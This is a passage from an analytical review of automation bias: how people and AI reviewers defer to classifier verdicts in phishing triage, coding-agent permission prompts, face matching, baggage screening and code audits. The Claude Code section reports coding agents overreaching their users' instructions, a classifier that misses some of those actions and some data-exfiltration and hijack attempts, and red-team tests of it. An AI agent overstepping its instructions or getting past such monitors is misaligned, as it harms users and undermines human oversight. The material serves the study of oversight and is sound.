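Bono argues for auto-closing emails that the classifier clears because analysts usually agree with the classifier about them, so there is "little benefit" in showing analysts those emails. But an analyst who misses 46% of wrongly cleared attacks still catches the other 54%, and auto-closing would let those through too.

We can use Bono's table to calculate how much recall is lost by auto-closing the emails that the classifier clears. If the classifier's recall is 80% and analysts confirm 88% of the malicious emails it flags, auto-closing gives an overall recall of 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%. If analysts also review the cleared emails, they catch 54% of the malicious ones, even with the deference Bono measured. This adds 0.20 × 0.54, or about 11 percentage points, for a total of about 81%.

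The same method gives expected results for a queue of five malicious and 20 harmless emails under four arrangements. The last row is a projection because Bono did not test that arrangement.

| Arrangement | Malicious emails caught | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (control group) | 4.1 of 5 | 82% | 7.1 of 20 |
| Verdicts shown, analysts review everything | 4.1 of 5 | 81% | 3.2 of 20 |
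| Verdicts shown, cleared emails auto-closed | 3.5 of 5 | 70% | 0.5 of 20 |
| Cleared emails reviewed with their verdicts hidden | 4.4 of 5 | 87% | 7.2 of 20 |

Bono reports a recall of 79% for the control group, slightly below the 82% that his error rates imply. On either figure, analysts who saw verdicts and reviewed every email caught about as many malicious emails as analysts without AI, and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Because they deferred to the AI, they missed more of the attacks it had cleared, but they made up most of the loss by confirming slightly more of those it had flagged. Recall falls when the organisation stops having analysts review every email.

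In terms of the joint miss formula, seeing the classifier's label raised the human miss rate on the classifier's errors from 17% to 46%. Hiding the label might restore the lower miss rate, as the last row assumes, but with many more false alarms.

### The case for auto-closing

For every attack they caught among the cleared emails, analysts who saw verdicts also called about five harmless ones malicious. These false alarms are a serious problem because each could set off an investigation or delay a genuine message.

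Analysts who saw the AI verdict spent an average of 1.8 minutes on a harmless email. (Bono's table labels the times as seconds, but they match his totals only if they are minutes.) Reading the 20 cleared emails in a queue therefore took about 36 minutes and caught about half an attack, or one attack per 67 minutes. In Microsoft's original pool, only 12% of reported emails were malicious. At that rate, if the classifier's precision and recall stayed at 80%, one cleared email in 37 would be malicious and each extra catch would take about two hours. For an analyst who costs $60 an hour, review would save money if a missed phishing email cost more than about $120 on average. That threshold excludes the time spent on about nine false alarms per catch.

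Bono's best argument, though, is that an analyst's two hours might do more good on another kind of alert. He expects the time savings to make phishing triage worthwhile for many teams that could not justify it before. A team that currently leaves most phishing reports unread would be better off with auto-closing, even at a recall of 70%.

Bono's main result is that analysts with the classifier found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. He attributes 83% of the gain to not opening harmless emails and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. When 12 emails in 100 are malicious, a control analyst opens all 100, while an analyst with a flawless classifier and auto-closing opens only the 12.

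The 6.5 figure assumes that the classifier makes no errors, and it made none on the 93 emails. Only 11 of those emails were malicious, though, and a classifier with a true recall of 80% would catch all 11 about 9% of the time. The savings would still be large with a less accurate classifier. With precision and recall at 80%, the gain falls to 5.0 times, and it falls further to 3.1 times if 20% of the emails are malicious.

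However, emails found per minute is a poor measure of protection, because Bono's formula for it includes the classifier's precision but not its recall. A classifier that flagged one obvious attack and cleared nine others would score as well as one that flagged all ten, if analysts handled the flagged emails equally well.

Bono assesses protection by comparing recall under auto-closing with recall in the control group. At 80% classifier accuracy, recall averaged 70% with auto-closing and 79% in the control group. After he adjusted for analysts' experience, the difference shrank to four percentage points and was not significant (p = 0.497). He infers that the productivity gains came without a loss of protection, but a non-significant difference does not show that there was no loss. The reported p-value is compatible with recall anywhere from about 15 points lower to eight points higher. Bono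 had also asked whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as three points either side of manual review, and his best estimate falls outside it.

The size of the adjustment is puzzling. Bono found that analysts with less than a year's experience had recall eight to nine points higher than the rest. They made up 20% of the group that saw verdicts and 31% of the control group. That imbalance would explain a difference of about one point between the groups, but the adjustment removed five.

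He also reports a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. This figure too assumes the flawless classifier. If analysts see only flagged emails and all of them are malicious, they cannot raise a false alarm, so their precision is always 100%. With the classifier at 80%, the improvement is 48%, and all of it comes from precision.

### How far the trial's results carry

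Bono works for the company that sells the product. He published enough detail for readers to check his conclusion against his data, but no independent team has repeated the trial yet. He excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%, three from the group with verdicts, six from the group with only the reordered queue and four from the control group. He says the exclusions do not affect the qualitative results.

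The planted errors matter more, because all the wrongly cleared emails were attacks that the real classifier had caught, so they may have been fairly easy to recognise. Attacks that a classifier really misses may also fool people. Analysts would then catch fewer than 54% of them, and review would be less useful than the recalculation suggests. On the other hand, Bono made sure that the false explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails, whereas the explanation for a real mistake might contain a claim that an attentive analyst could see was wrong.

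The analysts were also outsiders who could not check with a supplier or a colleague, so an organisation's own staff might catch more. On the other hand, the trial lasted about an hour, so it could not show how well analysts stay attentive over six months. Most teams also will not have accurate error rates for their classifier.

The product Microsoft sells already auto-closes alerts it judges to be false alarms. Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are false alarms. A successor product extends the same triage to alerts about user identities and cloud systems. Bono's trial did not test either type of alert, and analysts could be much more or less likely to catch a wrongly cleared login than a fake invoice.

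### Whether expertise protects

Bono's participants were security professionals, about a third of them with more than three years' experience, and they missed 46% of the attacks with false "benign" verdicts. In Skitka's flight simulation, undergraduates missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to announce. People often respond to findings of automation bias by saying that trained professionals would do better than volunteers. These two tasks are too different for a close comparison, but working in security clearly did not bring the miss rate near zero.

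The least experienced analysts had the highest recall. Bono attributes this to junior staff spending more of their day on reported phishing. If he is right, recent practice at the task matters more than years in the profession, which is a problem for organisations that plan to automate the task and keep a few senior people in reserve. He does not report whether experienced analysts deferred less to wrong verdicts.

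Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied experts outside security. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI prediction shown. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a type of DNA test.

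In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, a participant who had answered correctly without AI followed its wrong advice and changed to a wrong answer. This rate is not directly comparable with Bono's 46%, because its denominator includes the cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Some of the 38 changes might have happened without AI, because people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next. No group repeated the task unaided, so the number of such changes is unknown.

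The AI corrected 29 wrong judgments on the same threshold but made 38 correct ones wrong, even though the participants' estimates were closer to the truth on average. As in the flight simulation, the average hid a loss, which here affected cases that could change a patient's treatment.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance was 0.51. It fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the study compares experienced people with very experienced ones. Relying less on the AI is also different from knowing when it is wrong, because an expert who gives every prediction less weight will follow fewer good predictions as well as fewer bad ones.

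Time pressure did not change the rate of overturned judgments, which stayed at 19 in 280. But participants relied on the AI more with a ten-second countdown than without one (0.54 compared with 0.48), and when it misled them, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19.

The clearest evidence that some groups resist wrong advice comes from cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

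When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could have verified the right answer, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and members of the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The raw rates were 3.9% and 9.0%, but these include trials in which the advice was correct. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both.

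It is hard to say what protected the cadets. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing because there were only two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task may not be the full explanation. The cadets had also had military training and courses on AI, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

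They also report that the two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44% and 45%, which would mean the cadets did not avoid bad advice by ignoring good advice. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because it probably counts people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The number of trials behind it roughly matches the number of all easier trials with AI advice.

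For security teams, the larger gap is that the experiment tested only commission errors. Participants always gave their own answer before hearing a recommendation. An analyst whose classifier raises no alert gets no such prompt to think, so the cadets' results are weak evidence of how she would perform.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, make a broader case for expertise by comparing studies that reached contradictory results on automation bias. Of the studies that found the bias, five recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks unlike their own work. Three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found little or no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.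 Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the AI's advice.

This is a plausible explanation for part of the literature, and it should make readers wary of applying crowd-worker results to security analysts. But it comes from a count of about a dozen studies with no combined estimate of the effect, and a small study can easily miss a real bias. (Ziadeh and Knoche give nine studies with automation bias, but their three groups add up to ten.) Bono's trial is a strong counterexample. It had professional analysts, real emails and payment for accuracy, and the effect of a false "benign" verdict was large.

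Weak evidence suggests that people with less security experience defer more to AI. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 people who were not professional analysts look for phishing emails or network intrusions with help from a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. The LLM improved their results overall, but they tended to accept its confident answers whether or not these were right. Each participant judged only two or three items with the LLM. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone before using it, so some of the improvement in that task may have come from practice.

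Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, ran two focus groups of master's students with backgrounds in security. Eleven students worked unaided and ten used any LLM they liked. The students with LLMs did better on the easier questions, such as recognising a legitimate email, but on the hardest ones they often chose the wrong defence for a threat. Accuracy correlated with scores on a questionnaire about coping with stress, more strongly in the LLM group (0.86) than in the unaided group (0.49). Pekaric and colleagues suggest that resilient people make better use of AI and that others may over-rely on it. The study cannot measure deference, because only ten people used LLMs and the researchers did not plant any wrong advice.

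Expertise can also make people trust AI too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount even good AI advice, while novices followed bad advice without enough scrutiny. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore a correct AI result, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In security, an experienced analyst might dismiss a correct "malicious" verdict because the email looks ordinary to her.

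*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a deployment that may show some of this, in which an AI assistant drafted verdicts for analysts in a security operations centre. The analysts' verdicts matched the assistant's on 72 tickets and contradicted them on seven, all of which the assistant had labelled "malicious" and the analysts closed as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had reported malware named in an alert's reference notes as though it were on the computer. The other six could be sound judgments on ambiguous cases or real attacks that the analysts wrongly dismissed.

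No analyst in that centre overruled a "benign" draft. The assistant may never have wrongly cleared anything, or the analysts may have accepted its mistakes, and a record of disagreements cannot show which.

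## Experiments on access decisions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has used planted items to test human review of software permissions, as Bono did with emails. Its agent Claude Code writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer to approve commands one at a time, while in "auto mode" a classifier approves or blocks them.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic describes a trial comparing people with the classifier and cites it as one reason for preferring the classifier. By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

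### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands.

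The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length. The difference among testers looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. If it did not, people who approve everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

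Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since even testers near the start of a session approved about five in six dangerous commands. A likelier cause is that they didn't see judging commands as their task. Bono's control analysts only had to judge emails, and they missed 17% of the attacks. Anthropic's testers had a coding task that the prompts kept interrupting, which is the situation in which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts.

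The result is harder to interpret because Anthropic does not report how often testers blocked harmless commands, or whether they could have recognised the dangerous one if asked directly. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell dangerous from harmless) from the criterion (how much evidence she needs before she objects). Late in a session, testers may have become worse at telling the commands apart, or just more willing to approve them. Plainer wording might help if they did not understand the commands, but it would not help if they had stopped reading.

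### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

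If an objection from either the testers or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 5%.

If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16. If each command were a separate draw, a shortfall this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The testers never saw the classifier's verdict, so the shortfall can't come from deference to it and looks more like the shared difficulty that Strigini and colleagues described. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, most of the 116 misses could be repeats of one command that both the classifier and the testers got wrong, and we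 could infer little about other commands from the overlap.

Ghanem's ratio would be misleading here. The testers missed 95% of the planted commands that the classifier allowed and 86% of all the planted commands, which gives a ratio of 1.1. This appears close to independence, but with an overall miss rate of 86%, the ratio can't exceed 1.16 even if the testers catch none of the commands the classifier allowed.

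The testers' low catch rate was a bigger problem than the dependence between their errors and the classifier's. Even with fully independent errors, they would have raised the combined catch rate only to 90.5%. A reviewer who caught 54% of the classifier's misses, as Bono's analysts did with emails, would raise it to about 95%.

At the rates in this trial, a reviewer catches one extra dangerous command in every 176. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer would have to answer about 176,000 prompts for each extra catch, which would take roughly 240 hours at five seconds per prompt. Few organisations would pay for that, and a developer who has to answer that many prompts will look for a way to switch them off.

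### What the trial says about careful review

Anthropic sells the classifier that won this comparison and has not published the commands. The testers had little to lose, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read the prompt more carefully, though people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic describes the comparison as one with an average user "clicking through prompts" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

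Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026, in which people were doing their own work, that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in their projects or habits, and both figures omit harm that the safety systems failed to flag. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the trial.

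The more serious problem is that the hired testers did not know what the project's owner wanted. Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* suggests why this matters. The company tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

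In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, and so does a hired tester who did not make the request. The trial therefore excluded the main thing a developer could have added, which is knowledge of what they meant by their own request.

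Anthropic collected some of the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused them, so attentive users do catch overreaching agents. How often they do so is unknown, because the collection excludes actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves each action carefully, and calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

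### The classifier's own errors

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged, and can release it. The March figures show the downside of reducing false alarms.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
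| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

(The 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.)

If ten of every 10,000 actions overreach, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more overreaching action. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm the extra action does. A false alarm does fairly little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to continue after a refusal.

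Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action it should block. The classifier did worse on the overreaching actions when Anthropic also showed it those explanations and the results of earlier commands. Bono's analysts could open an explanation of each AI verdict, so they were not shielded from this kind of persuasion.

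Attacks may expose gaps that ordinary use does not. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure combines attacks Anthropic had studied with attacks it had never seen, so the miss rate on new ones could be higher. On the unseen attacks, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

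Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested three Claude models with 720 attempts each to hijack the agent through text it had read. None succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without the classifier, or about two in 2,160, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

The miss rates of 11% in the trial, 17% on overreaching actions and 7% on synthetic attacks were measured on different sets of dangerous actions, so they do not form a trend. None of them is an estimate of the classifier's miss rate in everyday use.

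### Matching faces with a label in view

Guards who compare travellers with passport photographs have one advantage over the software testers, because judging the match is their job, but they are still not very good at it when the face is unfamiliar. Studies of this task typically find error rates of 20% to 30%, and passport officers have often done no better than untrained people. Many systems now also show guards an algorithm's answer.

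Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how being told whether two faces match affects people's own judgment. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the responses of 343. A control group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or a human. Each pair carried one label in half of the booklets and the opposite label in the rest, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

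| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Accepting an impostor is the most dangerous mistake a guard can make. Volunteers did so for one pair in four when the label was "same person" and about one in six when it was "different people". The effect was almost identical whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment than the computer's.

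Howard and colleagues concluded that the labels changed people's criterion but not their sensitivity. On this reading, people could still see the differences between the faces, but they required less resemblance to accept a match when the label said "same person". If so, the effect is a bias in the decision rather than a loss of attention. The evidence for the shift is good, but the evidence that sensitivity did not change is weaker. It rests on overlapping margins of error, and measured sensitivity was slightly lower with "same person" labels (1.24) than without labels (1.39).

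The shift of eight percentage points is much smaller than the 29-point effect of false "benign" verdicts in Bono's trial. This may be because Bono told his analysts the AI was usually right, while the volunteers had no accuracy figure for the labels and could study the faces for as long as they liked.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found that people were generally less accurate when the system mislabelled a pair of faces than when it left the pair unresolved. A wrong answer from the system can therefore make a guard less accurate than no answer would.

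### Giving way to a better system

A random label is an unfair test of deference, because real face recognition systems are usually more accurate than the people using them. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 people a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time and told them its accuracy. Each participant saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, judged whether they matched, then saw the system's answer and could change their own.

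Average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% with the system's help, but stayed well below the 92.3% the system achieved alone. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell, in relative terms, by about 45% for pairs shown for two or five seconds and by 31% for pairs shown for ten. The difference between these conditions was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each.

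Participants deferred to the system mostly when they were unsure. On pairs where the system was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer in 33% of the cases where they had been guessing and in 7% of those where they had felt definite. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that, when the system disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only slightly more often when it was right (about half the time) than when it was wrong (about two-fifths of the time).

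The system was right in about nine of every ten disagreements, so participants would have scored higher by always deferring to it. But a guard who always defers provides no check on the system and will admit every impostor it accepts.

Lack of information explains part of this result. The faces had disappeared by the time the system's answer came up, so participants could not look again. They could only compare a fading memory with the answer of a system they knew to be better. A guard can look again at the traveller in front of him or ask a question.

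*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which people helped by a simulated facial recognition system never reached the accuracy of the system alone. In one condition, the system made errors only on the easiest pairs of faces, which more than 89% of people judged correctly. Participants still often failed to correct those errors. Nearly everyone could have judged these pairs correctly from the faces alone, so the system's wrong answers must have caused many of the participants' mistakes.

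Impostors are also rare, which makes them harder to catch. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed a quarter of mismatched face pairs when mismatches made up half of all pairs, but nearly half of the mismatches when they made up only 10%. In their own experiments, 16 of 160 pairs were mismatches, and a real face recognition system judged all 160 correctly. Although they told participants that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests, no participant matched its perfect score.

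One group of 54 people saw the system's similarity score for each pair, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups became better at distinguishing matches from mismatches, by about the same amount, but those who saw only the label were more inclined to say "match", even when they answered before seeing the system's verdict on a pair. Hiding each verdict until the reviewer has answered may therefore not fully restore her independence, because she has already learned what to expect from earlier verdicts.

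The label may not have created that tendency, though. A third group of 111 people worked without a system, and their criterion did not differ significantly from the label group's. People who see mostly matches come to expect matches, and the similarity score, unlike the label, may have counteracted this expectation.

Human and machine judgments of resemblance correlated at about 0.5 for matching pairs. Some faces that fool the system will therefore also fool the guard, whether or not he trusts its verdict. But because the correlation is only moderate, each could also catch some of the other's mistakes. Hua and colleagues point to earlier studies in which statistically combining separate human and machine judgments gave better results than either alone. Those studies used a formula to weigh the two answers, whereas a guard who sees the machine's answer has to weigh it against his own judgment.

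### Alarms on cabin baggage

Screeners at airport checkpoints often make the opposite mistake, dismissing alarms that are correct. Explosives detection systems mark areas of an X-ray image that may contain explosives. Some airports use on-screen alarm resolution, in which the screener looks at the marked area and decides whether to clear the bag. Others use what the industry calls automated decision, in which every bag with an alarm goes to a second inspection, where staff test it for traces of explosives or open it.

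Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested professional screeners at two international airports. They compared unaided screening with two uses of an explosives detection system, one in which screeners reviewed the system's alarms and one in which the system made the decision automatically. Detection was best when the system decided, with slightly more false alarms. Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without the system, which improved only their detection of bare explosives. For screeners with less than a year in the job, the system improved detection of both.

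Automated alarms improved the detection of bare explosives only when the screener could not overrule them, according to a summary in the dissertation *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*. The most likely reason is that the X-ray image contains too little information. A complete bomb has a power source, a detonator and usually wires, which a trained screener can recognise. A block of explosive without them may look like any other block, so a screener who finds nothing suspicious after a correct alarm can reasonably conclude that the alarm is false. Opening the bag would be a more reliable remedy than telling screeners to trust the system more, because it provides the evidence that the image lacks.

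Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners and found that their compliance with alarms also depended on the system's precision, meaning the share of alarms that were correct. The aid helped a lot when screeners performed poorly without it and very little when they performed well without it. If fewer than half of the alarms are correct, Hügli and colleagues advise giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond.

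Real checkpoints probably fall below that threshold. Suppose a system catches 75% of bombs and raises false alarms on 7% of other bags. Even if 3% of bags contained a bomb, far more than at any airport, about three in four alarms would be false.

An alarm can also make a screener miss something else. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, had 112 professional screeners look for bombs, guns and knives in realistic X-ray images, and analysed the results of 99. The simulated system searched only for explosives. One group saw false alarms only on harmless bags, another saw them only on bags that contained a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image, and a third saw both kinds.

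Screeners' detection rate for knives was about eight percentage points lower when some alarms pointed to the wrong place in a bag that held a knife. In the group where this was most common, only half of the bags with knives had a misplaced alarm. If the whole loss came from those bags, the effect there was about twice as large. There was no clear effect for guns, which are easier to spot.

The knife was visible in every case, so the screeners who missed it were paying attention to something else. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm. A security analyst could make the same mistake by checking the attachment that a classifier flagged, finding it harmless, and closing the email without noticing the altered bank details.

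The screeners were not generally complacent, however. They were much more likely to follow correct alarms than incorrect ones, and they did well on the bombs that the system missed. The system flagged 48 of the 64 bombs, or 75%, while the three groups of screeners found 90% to 93%. Even if they confirmed every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 bombs that the system missed. By comparison, Anthropic's testers caught 5% of their classifier's misses.

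The screeners were trained and had a single task, and nearly one in four of their images contained a threat. At real checkpoints, about 2% to 4% of images contain prohibited items, including the fake ones airports add to keep staff alert. Huegli and colleagues acknowledge that detection would probably be worse there.

They recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second inspection, without letting screeners dismiss the alarm, while screeners continue to examine every image for anything the system missed. Auto-closing in email triage does the reverse, since people review the emails the system flags but not the ones it clears.

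## Tests of AI reviewers in code review and vulnerability triage

An organisation that finds human review too slow or too unreliable can give the job to another AI model. Large language models now review code changes, sort vulnerability reports and investigate alerts. In several recent experiments, researchers deliberately misled these models, much as Bono misled his analysts.

### From code change to verdict

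When a developer proposes a code change, review software assembles a prompt for the model with the changed lines and usually some text about them. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that one such tool, PR-Agent, includes the contributor's title, branch name and description. Another, CodeRabbit, also includes commit messages, the developer's notes on each saved step. Some systems add the output of a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it.

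A model investigating a security alert also has to gather evidence. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a workflow that does this in three separate model calls. The first call takes the alert and a summary of the network logs and selects up to four prepared searches and a keyword search, which ordinary software runs. The second summarises the results. The third receives only that summary and returns "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or starts another round of searching. If the summary leaves out a suspicious login, the verdict cannot reflect it.

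The model similarly reads an outsider's vulnerability report, compares it with the code and judges whether the flaw is real.

When an AI reviewer clears an item, people often do not check it again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. A code change can go into the product if the organisation counts the model's approval as a review. If the model wrongly rejects a vulnerability report, the flaw stays unfixed.

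### False assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how far models defer to a static analyser. They used pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair made up of a version with a real vulnerability and the repaired version. Their analyser listed the risky operations in each function and, for each operation, which safety checks were present and which were missing.

They then falsified some of the notes. A vulnerable function got a false assurance that the missing check was there, with a line number for it. A repaired function got a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The model could refute either by reading the code in its prompt. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits. All the models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, so the results may not hold for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

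The results for one model, deepseek-chat, show the main pattern:

| Function | Notes shown | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | True | 75% |
| Vulnerable | False assurance | 64% |
| Repaired | True | 67% |
| Repaired | False alarm | 79% |

Liu and Gao added seven models to test whether the pattern would repeat, and false assurances also lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. They often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check, found it and cleared the function.

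During an audit, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, by a conservative count. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could refute most claims of both kinds, so the main problem during the audit was that it did not check the assurances.

The 11-point drop for deepseek-chat probably overstates the harm from the false assurance itself, because the comparison was with true notes that warned of the missing check. Such notes had raised detection by about six points over no notes, though not significantly, so roughly half of the drop may come from losing a correct warning. The models also had a reason to believe the analysis, since they were told in the prompt that it was exact for the function's code. But that statement also covered the alarms, which the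 models often disputed.

Showing the reviewer everything the analyser had correctly found raised accuracy by only two points in the two configurations tested, which could be chance. A team that adds an analyser's output to its reviewer's prompt may therefore be taking a risk for little benefit.

### Which countermeasures worked

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. Printing the relevant source line beside each note did not help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note. Deleting all assurances did not help either, and it lowered detection by ten points when the notes were true.

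The most promising instruction described each assurance as a claim that still needed to be verified. It raised detection when the assurances were false from 64% to 82% on the original functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, which was not statistically significant. The first test alone may therefore have overstated how well the instruction works.

A separate checking step did better. One call to the model compares every claim with the code, and the audit then receives the refuted claims marked as contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, with the hypotheses fixed beforehand, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not lower detection when the notes were true. During development, withholding the refuted claims had helped less than listing them. For a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose six points under false assurances and fell five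 points with true notes, but neither change was significant.

The checking step doubles the number of calls and can reject valid warnings. In the check-only test, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the analyser's true concerns.

### A model in the analyst's place

Bono's analysts showed a similar asymmetry, since only false "benign" verdicts had a significant effect on them. Liu and Gao compare this pattern to automation bias and suggest that people start searching after an alarm and stop after an assurance. This fits Mosier and Skitka's definition of the bias.

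The causes may be quite different, though. A model does not get bored after half an hour or rush to finish, so Bainbridge's vigilance argument and approval fatigue do not apply to it. Liu and Gao mention that models trained to agree with their users may accept statements that reduce their work, but did not test this.

The remedies also differ between people and models. People who record a judgment before seeing an AI's advice tend to rely on the advice less, according to research that Liu and Gao cite. When deepseek-chat gave a verdict before seeing the notes, its detection under false assurances rose by only five points. However, software can force a model to check every claim on every item, which no manager can enforce with people.

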